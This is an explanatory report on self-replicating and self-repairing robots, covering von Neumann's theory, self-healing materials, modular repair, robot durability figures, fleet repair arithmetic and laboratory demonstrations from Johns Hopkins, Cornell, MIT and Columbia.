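# Self-replicating and self-repairing robots linked to satellites: feasibility and risk

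## What would a self-repairing, self-copying, satellite-linked robot have to do?

A self-replicating robot builds a working copy of itself, which can then build another. A self-repairing robot recovers its function after damage without human help, either by fixing itself or by having other robots fix it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine self-replication in the late 1940s, and engineers have since proposed such machines for manufacturing on Earth and industry on the Moon. Analysts of war and artificial intelligence also consider the possibility of a robot population that repairs itself, multiplies, gets information from satellites and keeps operating with nobody in charge.

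Such a robot would have to repair itself, copy itself, receive information from satellites, and make decisions without people. A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. A tractor that steers itself by satellite navigation receives information and makes small decisions, but it cannot mend a flat tyre or build another tractor. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Claude Shannon (1958), the founder of information theory, listed adaptation, self-reproduction and self-repair as distinct things that a theorist might want to reproduce in a machine.

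### Four abilities that can exist apart

*Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) defines self-repair as replacing damaged modules with working ones so that the robot can continue its task. A module is a ready-made unit, with its own motor and electronics, from which a robot is assembled. Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, describes walking machines from Northwestern University whose modules are spheres, each containing a motor, a battery and a computer. If a researcher cuts off a limb, the machine finds another way to move. This is closer to what Shannon called adaptation, because the limb is not replaced and each further loss leaves the machine with less to work with. Full repair requires a spare part and something able to fit it.

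Yeast in dough is an everyday example of self-copying, since it turns sugar into more yeast. The 2017 survey calls self-reproduction the "ultimate form of self-repair", and the reasoning holds for modular robots, because a machine that could replace any one of its modules could also put together a complete second set if it had an endless supply of them. But a machine that can copy itself can't necessarily repair itself. Von Neumann's design could copy itself but had no means of maintaining itself, and Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, judge it very vulnerable to damage from outside.

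A phone works out its position from timing signals that navigation satellites broadcast to everyone, and it sends nothing back. A remote farmhouse with satellite internet has a two-way link through a terminal (an antenna with a modem). A robot can use either kind of link, but neither supplies the manipulators or parts it would need to repair or copy itself.

Onboard autonomy is a robot's ability to decide and act using only its own sensors and computer, with no outside link. A robot vacuum cleaner does this when it steers around a chair. A child's toy drone has almost no onboard autonomy, because the child flies it by teleoperation, meaning that a person controls the robot from a distance. A satellite link often substitutes for autonomy by letting a person or a large, distant computer make the decisions, so a satellite-linked robot is not necessarily autonomous. A robot that relies on the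 link for this purpose stops being useful when the link fails.

### Assembling, fabricating and copying software

Copying causes more confusion than the other three abilities because people use the word for three different processes. Someone can copy the software that runs one robot onto another robot. A robot can assemble a copy from a stock of ready-made modules. A robot can also fabricate a copy by making the parts from raw materials and then assembling them, and only this process frees it from human suppliers.

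In 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed an "artificial living plant" that would copy itself "not from artificial parts in a stock room but from materials in nature" (quoted by Taylor and Dorin). The machine would extract those materials from air, water and soil, refine them with energy from sunlight, make them into parts, and finally assemble the parts into a duplicate. Moore expected the chemical engineering to be the most difficult part, harder than the assembly.

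Researchers draw the line between these jobs in different places. *Evolution of Things* (2011) reserves "self-replication" for the making of the basic modules and calls the joining of modules "self-assembling". By that usage, robots in 2011 could produce working copies of modular structures as long as somebody kept up the stock, while self-replication remained unsolved "even in principle". Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, is more generous. He counts both as self-replication, treats the difference as one of degree, and offers a ratio to measure it:

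degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of each part

If complexity is measured by counting components, a robot made of ten identical modules with 500 components each has a complexity of 5,000. A robot that assembles a copy from those modules scores 5,000 divided by 500, or 10. A robot that built the same machine from single screws, gears and wires would score 5,000. Chirikjian put the artificial replicators of his day at tens or hundreds and a bacterium at perhaps millions. Where the parts differ widely, he recommends dividing by the complexity of the most complicated one. A single microprocessor from outside then keeps the score low, even if the robot casts or prints the rest of its hardware.

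Chirikjian's point about degree is fair, because bacteria also take in sugars, amino acids and other complex molecules. But a bacterium finds sugar in its surroundings, while a motor with a microprocessor has to come from a factory. The origin of the parts matters more than the score in judging whether people could stop a population of robots from growing.

News headlines can add to the confusion. *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021) reports a result about xenobots, which are tiny clusters of frog cells. The result has little bearing on robots made of steel and silicon, because the xenobots' parts were living cells that no machine had to manufacture.

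Copying software is by far the easiest of the three jobs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that self-reproduction can look trivial to people who copy files every day, but that von Neumann was concerned with a different problem, how to assemble a machine from parts. Copying software can change what existing robots do, quickly and at almost no cost, but it can't produce more robots. When a manufacturer sends an update to ten thousand robots, it creates ten thousand new copies of a program without adding to the number of robots.

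### How von Neumann's machine copies itself

Von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Workshop experience suggests that it could not, since a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it cuts. A machine that builds its copy from a plan must also give the copy that plan, and if the plan has to contain a plan of itself, the result is an infinite regress.

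Von Neumann imagined the machine in surroundings that supplied everything it needed. Burks (1969), who edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished book on the subject, describes them in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* as a boundless lake with parts drifting on its surface. The parts are switches and delays for computing, rigid girders, a muscle-like element that moves things, elements that cut and fuse, and sensors that recognise the other parts. The machine catches a part and tests what it is. If it is the wrong part, the machine throws it back and tries another (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Even the memory tape is made of girders, with a protruding girder for a one and a gap for a zero.

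The copying then goes as follows.

1. A constructor, A, takes the description of any machine X and builds X from the drifting parts. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) writes this as (A, d_X) → X, where d_X is the description.
2. A copier, B, takes any description and duplicates it mark by mark, without carrying out the instructions in it.
3. A controller, C, switches on A, then switches on B, places the duplicate description inside the newly built machine and releases that machine.
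4. A, B and C together make up a machine D. An engineer writes a description of D and puts it into D.
5. When D runs, A builds a second D, which as yet holds no description. B duplicates the description and C inserts the duplicate. Two complete machines now exist, and either can begin again.

The regress disappears because the machine uses one description in two ways. The constructor, A, interprets it, and the copier, B, copies it without interpreting it. *Dalek* (2026), a paper that applies the scheme to software agents, points out that the description therefore never has to describe itself, because copying reproduces it. Similarly, a photocopier can copy the blueprints of a photocopier as easily as a shopping list. The copier can also run before the constructor, as in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, with the same result.

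An engineer can also add the description of another product, F, to the tape, and the machine then makes an F along with each copy of itself. Taylor and Dorin call such a machine a maker-replicator. This is the kind with economic or military uses, since a robot that made only more robots like itself would be of little use to its owner. A copying error in the description of F changes the product but leaves the machine able to copy itself, so its descendants inherit the change. Von Neumann wanted this because he hoped that machines would grow more capable over the generations, as living things have.

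The construction answers the logical objection by showing that a machine can make another as complicated as itself. Copying alone takes less machinery. Langton's loops, simple patterns in a simulated grid of cells, reproduce with no obvious need for a universal constructor, a part like A that can build whatever a description specifies. A universal constructor adds the ability to make other things.

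*Tests of constructor theory* (2026) argues that von Neumann's model does not settle whether self-reproduction can arise under real physical laws without surroundings designed to suit it. According to constructor theory, which describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible, it can, and accurate self-reproduction under such laws requires a stored description separate from the machinery that acts on it. The question matters more for the origin of life than for robotics, where engineers do the designing.

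The proof leaves open the questions of materials, energy and precision, which would take nearly all of a robot builder's effort. Von Neumann's machine does not have to make its parts, which are already fairly sophisticated. He warned in 1949 that if the parts are too large and too capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A robot that clicks together a few motorised modules comes close to losing the problem in this way, because the factory that made the modules has already done most of the work. Burks adds that elements on this scale cannot represent the chemistry or physics of reproduction, and that von Neumann meant the model to cover only control and logic.

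Freitas and Merkle report that von Neumann also set energy aside, thinking he might later add a battery to the list of parts. Moore, who had to account for energy, concluded that solar-powered replicators would have to be small, or at least very thin, because the energy a machine needs to build its copy grows with its mass, while the sunlight it can catch grows only with its surface area.

Von Neumann's model leaves out imprecision, because a part in his lake is either the right one or the wrong one. Real gears are always slightly off, and a robot that makes its own with slightly worn tools can pass the error on to later copies. Chirikjian treats this as a problem of errors that build up over generations, and proposes symmetrical parts as one way to catch them. He also stresses how much depends on the way the parts are arranged. A robot that has to recognise, turn over and fit randomly scattered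 parts has a much harder task than one that picks them off a rack.

Von Neumann died in 1957 before fully designing the lake machine, which was estimated to need hundreds of thousands or millions of parts. He got further with a version on a grid of cells, which needed about 200,000 of them. The first computer implementation of that version, somewhat simplified, appeared only in 1995. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) divides the constructor and the copier into 19 small machines built from blocks. Each has a single task, such as sorting, copying or building, and most fit in a space of about 120 blocks. Computer simulations support the design. The paper also claims that physical self-replication is within reach of current technology, but simulations of blocks cannot establish this.

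### How the idea spread

Robots that build robots appeared in fiction before they appeared in mathematics. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, cite the island factory in the play *R.U.R.*, and in 1955 Philip K. Dick ended his story *Autofac* with miniature factory seeds flying into space. That same year, *Scientific American* introduced von Neumann's scheme to general readers. It published Moore's proposal in 1956, with a best-case estimate of five to ten years and $50–70 million. A year later, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse described a "technical germ-cell", a minimal workshop that could grow into a whole industrial plant. Space engineers took up the idea because launching heavy equipment from Earth is expensive. NASA's study of a self-replicating lunar factory dates from 1980, and *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*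 (2016) proposes starting with simpler machines that cannot yet copy themselves and having each generation build a more capable one. Moore had advised against giving his artificial plants the power to evolve, and in 1958 the *Montreal Gazette* feared a replicator that got "out of control" when it reported on a film of wooden blocks that, when shaken, linked up into copies of a starting pair. Risk analysts later took up the danger of runaway replication. Chirikjian suggests leaving the robots dependent on an imported part that they cannot make, such as a computer chip, so that they run short of it when deliveries end.

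## Can robots repair themselves or each other?

Robots wear out, so a population that cannot repair its members shrinks even if nobody switches it off. Researchers have built soft skins that close their own cuts, walking robots that find a new gait after losing a leg, and modular robots that discard a failed module and attach a working one. The robots now used in factories and warehouses have almost none of these abilities, and people repair them. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a robot that can find the fault in another robot, open it up, fit a new part and return it to work without a person in control.

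### Materials that heal cuts

A puncture disables a soft robot that moves by inflating air chambers. Terryn and colleagues (2017), in *Self-healing soft pneumatic robots*, made a gripper, a hand and artificial muscles from a rubbery polymer whose chemical cross-links break when heated and re-form as it cools. After a cut, they heated the part to roughly 80 °C so that the cut faces flowed together. The links then re-formed across the gap as the part cooled.

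In *Autonomous self-healing optical sensors for damage intelligent soft-bodied systems* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Cornell University ran light through strands of a polymer that heals at room temperature. A cut dimmed the light, then closed by itself. The researchers punctured one leg of a small four-legged soft robot six times. Each cut healed in about a minute, and the robot adjusted its gait to the damage it had sensed.

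Self-healing polymers can rejoin surfaces that still touch, but they can't replace material that has worn away or repair a stripped gear, a burnt-out motor or a cracked circuit board. A humanoid robot is mostly gears, motors and circuit boards, so a self-healing skin would protect it from scratches and leaks but not from the failures that usually stop it.

### Software that relearns movement

A damaged robot can also find another way to move without repairing itself. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell, demonstrated this in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). Their four-legged robot had eight motorised joints and started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then simulated candidate bodies and kept those that would have tilted in the same way. For the next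 movement, it chose the one for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most, because that would rule out the most wrong candidates. After 16 rounds, the robot used the best candidate to plan a walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the readings no longer fitted the model, so the robot worked out a new model with a shorter leg and planned a limp to suit it.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a faster way for robots to recover from damage. Before any damage, a computer spent about two weeks simulating a six-legged robot and stored some 13,000 ways for it to walk, each with an expected speed. Once damaged, the robot tried the most promising gait and measured its real speed. It then updated the expected speeds of that gait and similar ones, and tried the next. It stopped when the speed of a gait it had tried was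 close to the highest speed still expected from any gait. The robot recovered a working gait in under two minutes after each of five kinds of leg damage, and the same method worked on a robotic arm with joints broken in 14 different ways.

The 2006 robot produced a model of its damage that a mechanic could use to repair it. The 2015 robot was fast because it never worked out what had broken, but this meant it did not show which part to replace.

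Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and named control that tolerates hardware failures and falls as one of the field's trends. But relearning, like the adaptation of Northwestern's modular walkers, works only while the robot has limbs to spare, and a humanoid with a dead knee has no spare leg. The surviving joints also carry more load, which probably makes them fail sooner.

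### Modular robots that replace a failed unit

A robot can regain lost function if its broken part is replaced. For modular robots, the *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* divides this repair into detecting the failed module, ejecting it and fitting a spare, so these robots usually carry more modules than they need. Freitas and Merkle mention Fractum, a Japanese machine from the 1990s that was claimed to be the first self-repairing mechanical system with more than ten modules.

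Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) tested the idea at Columbia University in New York. In *Robot Metabolism*, they use "metabolism" to mean that a robot grows and repairs itself by absorbing parts from its surroundings or from other robots, without help from an outside machine. Their module is a 280-gram motorised bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres, with magnetic connectors at its ends that attach to other bars from almost any angle. Six bars form a tetrahedron that can crawl and topple. Adding a seventh as a walking stick increases its speed down a 10-degree slope by two-thirds.

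In the repair test, the tetrahedron had to replace the bar it used as a walking stick. Each bar is programmed to pull in both ends when its battery runs low, which retracts its magnets and makes it let go. The tetrahedron crawled up to a spare bar and latched on. The bar with the low battery then contracted, dropped off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare after about three minutes, and was walking with it a little over six minutes after the start.

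A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment, either directly or by starting short pre-programmed movements. The tetrahedron also needed the slope to pick up the spare. A flat battery is a mild failure, since the bar still has enough power for one last movement. A bar with a jammed motor could not have let go, so the robot would have had to drag it along.

Repair was less reliable after uncontrolled damage. Wyder and colleagues let their robots crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge so that the magnetic joints broke on impact, though the bars stayed intact. Some robots pulled themselves back into shape, one after four minutes of manoeuvring, but others lost bars that rolled out of reach. In another experiment, a finished tetrahedron lifted loose bars into place to form a second one. The researchers needed 61 trials to find a workable setup, which then succeeded three times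 in ten. Operator errors, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections caused most of the failures.

Some assembly can happen by chance. Bars that received random commands formed the flat six-bar shape in 44.3% of 2,000 simulated 20-minute runs, though the researchers had placed them where this was likely. No run produced a tetrahedron.

Spare parts are the larger difficulty. Each bar contains more than $200 of bought materials, and no arrangement of bars can make another bar. Freitas and Merkle note that most modular designs also cannot make their own modules. In *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a person can steer one robot through assembling a second from Columbia's newer modules, but these also arrive ready-made. A group of robots can keep going for a while by taking modules from failed robots, but its number of working modules can then only fall.

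### Robots that service other robots

Most robots in use are not modular, so another machine would have to open them up to repair them. The easiest and most frequent job is changing the battery. Humanoid batteries last from about 90 minutes to five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 humanoid swapping its own battery at a rack in about three minutes. Battery packs are easy for a robot to swap because engineers designed them for it, with one shape, one latch and a known position.

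Robots in orbit have the longest record of repair work because sending a human mechanic there costs so much. Dextre, a two-armed robot on the International Space Station, has replaced batteries and cameras outside the station. In 2014 it worked on a camera on the station's own robot arm, which the Canadian Space Agency presented as the first robotic self-repair in space. People on the ground controlled Dextre during all this work. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists what space robots have yet to demonstrate, including exchanging hundreds of parts a year and repairing a disabled maintenance robot. A newer servicing craft, the Mission Robotic Vehicle, launched in July 2026, but *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) counts the launch only as deployment, with no autonomous repair completed so far.

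The habitation paper also lists what a machine needs for robots to maintain it: replaceable units within reach, screws that stay attached when loosened, places to grip, connections that can be shut off, and access for testing. Few machines on Earth meet these requirements. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) deals with old industrial control units, which technicians routinely repair but nobody designed for robots to open. The cell's software maps how each device fits together, plans which part to remove next, controls the force of its tools and checks the result by camera. A person can take over by teleoperation. Disassembly is only the first step in a repair, but the work is directly relevant because a robot's own motor controllers use similar electronics.

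*Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) uses "self-repairing" to mean that the robot talks a person through the repair. Participants mended a physical puzzle while an animated robot gave spoken instructions. Current AI models may well be good enough to explain a repair, so this approach could be useful soon, but it still needs a person to do the physical work.

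Robots' hands are their greatest weakness as mechanics. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, writes that companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none has made them survive heavy use. He lists engine repair among the jobs that require longer planning than robots can now manage, and a stuck bolt among the surprises that force a new plan. Such surprises are common in repair because a broken machine no longer matches its drawings.

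### How long do robots last?

Robot makers publish running hours far more readily than failure rates. Figure, a Californian company, had its Figure 02 humanoid load sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running and "minimal hardware failures", but doesn't give the number of failures. The forearm failed most often, so for the next model engineers removed a circuit board and some moving cables from the wrist. The company had aimed for zero human interventions per shift, but Assembly Magazine pointed out that it released no data on how well the robots met its targets.

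In October 2026 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that the newer Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), the aim was to run the robot until it broke and expose faults that short demonstrations miss. But the robot drew its power through a cable, and walking does not test its hands.

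Agility Robotics, an American competitor, has the largest total, with more than 65,000 hours logged by its Digit humanoids at nine customer sites. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) reports this figure from the company's stock-market filing. The five-year lifespan in the filing is an assumption used to project revenue, not a measurement. The prices may be more informative. A customer pays about $200,000 for the robot, then $36,000 a year, or 18% of the price, for software and maintenance. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects Agility's stock-market listing to bring quarterly news of mechanical problems, so better figures may follow.

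Hands have the worst durability figures. In *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), a Chinese report on the short lives of robot parts, a manager at a robot company complains that some hands it had bought broke after about 50 lifts of a 5-kilogram load. The maker, Inspire Robots, calls the case atypical and cites load tests of up to a million cycles. Dong Qinpeng of the warehouse-robot company Geek+ estimates that leading makers' simpler hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so such a hand lasts between one and two months, and Dong's estimate is about one month.

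More elaborate hands last no longer. 古月 (2026), in *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, an article on humanoids starting factory work, cites unnamed industry insiders who say touch-sensitive hands last a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial use. These hands cost upwards of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) each. If a hand costs 150,000 yuan and lasts two months, replacements would cost 900,000 yuan a year for each arm, more than the price of many complete Chinese humanoids. All these figures come from people who make, buy or sell robots, and none from an independent test laboratory.

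Public figures for drones are older. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Reliability Study* (2003) put the average time between failures at about 55 flight hours for an improved version of the Predator and about 11 for the smaller Hunter. Both aircraft are long out of date, and many of the small drones in today's wars fly only once, so there is nothing to repair.

Robots also stop working without breaking. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) reports that six humanoids from the Chinese company AgiBot started a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November 2026, and four finished it. One of the remaining two could not manage shelf-stocking. The last could not get round a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop, and somebody had to fetch it even though it needed no spare parts.

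### What would repair cost a fleet of robots?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot fails once every 168 working hours, a week of round-the-clock work, and that another robot needs 8 hours to repair it. Each hour of work then creates 8/168 of an hour of repair, so repair takes up about 5% of the fleet's labour. In a fleet of 100, roughly five robots would be repairing another five at any time. Even if each repair took 24 hours, repair would take up only 14% of labour, so the fleet would still have enough labour to repair itself.

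Spare parts are another matter. Each robot would fail about 50 times a year. If the average repair used up parts worth 2% of a robot, every robot would consume a whole robot's worth of parts each year, and the fleet would need an industry behind it big enough to rebuild it annually. Delays hurt as well. The share of time a robot can work is

working share = 168 ÷ (168 + 8 + hours spent waiting for the part)

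This comes to 95% if the part is in stock and 49% if it takes a week to arrive, although the mechanics do no more work in the second case.

Replacing a failed part instead of the whole machine can greatly reduce imports. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers a base with 100 half-tonne machines, 8% of which fail each year. Replacing the failed machines takes 4 tonnes of imports a year. If robots can fix 80% of the failures by fitting a 100-kilogram part, imports drop to 1.44 tonnes. A human mechanic fitting the same parts would achieve the same saving, because it comes from replacing less mass.

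Diagnosis is the other limit. A robot mechanic that picked the wrong part half the time would need two attempts on average, and the fleet could handle the extra work. Failures that are never fixed do far more harm because the losses add up. If robots repaired 98% of failures and wrote off the rest, only 36% of the fleet would be left after 50 failures each (0.98^50). To keep 95% of the fleet for a year, they would have to repair 999 out of every 1,000 failures.

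Robots are a long way from the reliability that repair requires, even on much simpler work. 古月 points out that a robot with 99% success on each movement gets through ten in a row only about 90% of the time. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, reportedly needed three months to raise the success rate of one nut-fitting station from 90.2% to 98%. A robot can often retry a failed step, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean a lost robot. But a retry helps only if the robot notices its mistake and hasn't broken anything, and a robot making repairs under fire may not get a second try.

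A few people can keep many robots working if each intervention is short. By the habitation paper's arithmetic, 100 robots that each need one half-hour intervention a day take up 50 hours of operators' time, or about six people on eight-hour shifts. If each intervention takes five minutes, one person can nearly cover all 100 in a shift. Agility engineers Bogle and Corpuz (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, rank cutting repair time above preventing failures, though they are concerned mainly with software and networks, where a restart often counts as the repair.

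Without people, the service robots would have to repair one another, and a very small group would soon have no working robot left to do it. The paper considers two service robots that each fail once in five years and take 48 hours to restore. Both would be down at the same time about once in 2,300 years. By the same formula, both would be down four or five times a year with the invented numbers above (a failure every 168 hours and an 8-hour repair). A larger group is much safer if its members fail independently, but a faulty software update or a bad batch of motors would disable the service robots together with the robots they were supposed to repair.

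## Has any robot built a copy of itself?

Several robots have built copies of themselves, but only in laboratories and from parts that people had made and placed within reach. A small tracked robot at Johns Hopkins University did so in 2003 without anyone steering it, and its copies could do the same. Later robots have copied themselves with stronger joints and in less orderly surroundings, but none made the motors, batteries or chips for their copies.

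### Johns Hopkins and Cornell, 2002–2007

The Johns Hopkins work began as a course taught by Gregory Chirikjian. Freitas and Merkle recount that in the spring of 2002, eight groups of students designed replicators from Lego kits, under rules that favoured many simple parts over a few complicated ones. A person drove these robots by remote control. Suthakorn, a researcher under Chirikjian, then built one that needed no driver, with help from a local high-school student.

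Suthakorn's robot had four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. The parts for the copy lay at known places on a two-by-three-metre surface marked with blue lines and silver spots. The robot followed a line to the right tread, gripped it, followed another line to the new controller, and pushed the two together. It fetched the left tread and the gripper in the same way. Magnets and shaped blocks aligned the parts, so the robot did not have to be precise.

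Building one copy took 135 seconds. The copy switched itself on 20 seconds later, followed a line to the starting point and began the same procedure. According to Freitas and Merkle, Suthakorn ran more than 20 trials and saw slight grasping errors in a few, when somebody had placed a part badly. He reported that all the copies could also complete the process, which meets the "fertility test" that NASA's lunar factory study recommended in 1980.

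This is still one of the best results for autonomy, but the robot's task was small. It made three trips and three pushes, guided by lines on the floor. Half of what von Neumann's machine does is copy instructions, but this robot never had to because the new controller arrived with its program installed.

Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell used identical parts instead. Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) presented robots made of cubes about 10 centimetres wide in *Self-reproducing machines*. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal, and electromagnets on its faces grip or release other cubes. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* adds that every cube has a microprocessor holding the instructions for copying, and that sensors detect when a new cube has attached.

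The Cornell announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a tower of four cubes builds a copy of itself. The tower bends over and sets one of its own cubes on the table. The remaining three pick up new cubes from feeding points and add them to the new stack. A tower cannot reach across another of the same height, so the unfinished copy helps by bending and finally stands up. According to the original figure caption, reprinted in the blog post *Robotics* (2005), the process took about two and a half minutes, and people only refilled the two feeding points. But the cubes drew their power from contacts in the table, so neither robot could have worked away from it.

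Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2007) later reported in *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics* that two physical versions of the cubes each achieved two generations of reproduction, presumably meaning that a copy built another copy. The group also used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and varies the best designs, to find new self-copying machines. According to Zyga (2007) in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction*, the search looked first for a flat shape that could reach the modules around it, then for a sequence of movements that would turn those modules into a replica. It found three designs that could copy themselves completely.

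Zykov imagined using the robots on a spacecraft. The crew would fill spare room with cubes and add one or two assembled robots, which could build whatever machine an unforeseen problem required. This is a sensible use for a robot that can assemble but not manufacture, because the mission needs a variety of machines from a fixed stock of cubes rather than a growing number of robots.

Meanwhile the Johns Hopkins group tried to give its robots simpler parts. Suthakorn wanted to replace the programmable controller with transistor circuits and a mechanical code. In the 2003 course, students had to build a robot arm with a control circuit and a program that could both be copied. The program was to be 10 to 100 bits long and made of Lego pieces. *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) continued this work.

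In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) presented a robot that assembled six subsystems into an exact working replica in an only partly structured environment. They measured how simple the subsystems were by counting the active elements in each and the connections between them. They argue that a self-copying robot should consist of many simple parts rather than a few complex modules. That seems right, since simpler parts leave more of the work to the robot and less to the supplier. But the six subsystems were ready-made and still far more complex than basic parts such as screws, wire and transistors.

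### Frog cells that gather other cells

Xenobots, which are clusters of frog cells, have copied themselves for more generations than these robots are reported to have done. For *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took stem cells from frog embryos and let them stick together in balls of about 3,000 cells. Within days the balls grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim.

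The researchers put 12 balls into a dish 6 centimetres wide with about 60,000 loose cells. The balls swam around without being steered and pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could stick together, grow hairs over about five days, and swim away as a new cluster. The balls' movement was essential, since no clusters formed in dishes that held only loose cells.

The researchers moved the young clusters to a new dish with fresh cells to start the next generation. Copying stopped after one generation in four of the five trials and after two generations in the fifth. Each generation had fewer and smaller clusters than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim.

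Kriegman and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search in simulation for a parent shape that would keep the copying going longer. The search produced a C-shaped body whose opening collects loose cells. They sculpted real clusters into this shape, and copying lasted for up to four generations. But the C-shaped parents produced round offspring, so the improved design was lost after the first generation. Von Neumann's machine avoids this loss by passing on a description of itself.

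The paper also raises the prospect of "exponential utility", in which self-copying machines could do useful work at an ever faster rate. Kriegman and colleagues tested this only in simulation, where clusters nudged wires into place, which switched on small lights. The number of lights grew with the square of time, much slower than exponential growth in the long run, and the process needed fresh loose cells throughout. Real clusters fall apart after 10 to 14 days, when their stored energy runs out, and each round of copying takes about a week.

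The clusters also do less of the building than the word "replication" suggests. They push cells together, and the cells then attach to each other, form a ball and grow the hairs. Steel gears and electric motors don't assemble themselves when placed together.

### A robot that solders its copy together

Robots that join their parts with magnets tend to have weak joints, which kept an earlier walking robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from building another. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld solved this problem with solder in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024). Their robot is a jointed arm that walks over a lattice of building blocks, holding on with a gripper at each end. It consists of eight modules, whose frames are circuit boards with pads of low-melting solder. A module heats its pads until the solder flows, then lets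 the joint cool.

A person had to supply the new modules one at a time at a fixed place, where the robot stacked them, and wire the second robot to a power supply after its first module was in place. A central computer planned the movements in advance and sent them to the robots by Wi-Fi. When the copy became too tall for the original to reach its top, the copy bent down to help, much as Cornell's tower had done. Each joint took about six minutes to solder, so the seven joints between eight modules would need about 40 minutes of soldering alone.

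The two robots then built a short beam together, with one passing building blocks to the other. Few demonstrations go this far. A self-copying builder might be useful because it can add robots to suit the job, but in this demonstration the copy did not build a third robot. In a separate test, Smith and colleagues had a robot walk back and forth along a beam, and 7.1% of its attempts failed, mostly because it could not detect when a step had gone wrong. If that rate applies to each step, the robot would complete ten steps without a failure less than half the time.

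### Robotic Budding

The latest demonstration comes from Columbia University, where Lipson now works. Columbia's earlier robots, built from magnetic bars, could already assemble a second tetrahedron under human control. In *Robotic Budding*, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues use a new module that can form robots of different shapes. They built a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal" with two rear flippers.

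The module consists of two hollow triangular frames connected by two hinges. It contains a battery, a small wireless computer and two motors. Each hinge turns through about 90 degrees, so the module can lie flat or fold to form part of a three-dimensional body. Each end has five permanent magnets, three at the corners of the triangle and two halfway along its outer edges. Either end can attach to either end of another module, so the robot can pick up a spare module without first turning it the right way round.

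In the longer demonstration, a seal started with five flat spare modules scattered around it. A person watched the seal and steered it from a web browser with three commands: step forward, turn left and turn right.

1. The operator drove the seal up to a spare until the magnets snapped together, and judged by eye whether they had.
2. The operator repeated this for the other four spares. The seal was now part of a connected body of ten modules, half of them still flat.
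3. The five new modules folded into a second seal while still attached to the parent.
4. The operator started a pre-programmed separation sequence, in which the two seals moved against each other until the magnetic connection between them broke.
5. The operator drove the new seal through several turns to show that it could move independently.

Separation is difficult because permanent magnets are always on, whereas Cornell's electromagnets could release when the current changed. The two seals have to pull hard enough to break the connection between them without breaking any inside their own bodies. The trilobite went through the same process with three spares.

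Zhang and colleagues also set a condition for a true copy. Each robot can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for every module and a line for every connection. After separation, the diagrams of the parent and offspring must have the same number of dots and match the diagram of the intended design. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because five flat modules can have the same diagram as a finished seal. The offspring must also fold into the right shape.

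They also measure the share of all modules that end up on the expected side after separation, with the original modules in the parent and the collected ones in the offspring. Both the seal and the trilobite score 1 because the parent keeps its whole body, which is why the researchers call the process budding rather than splitting. The Cornell tower would score about 0.75 because it began its copy with one of its own four cubes and had to replace that cube from the feeding points.

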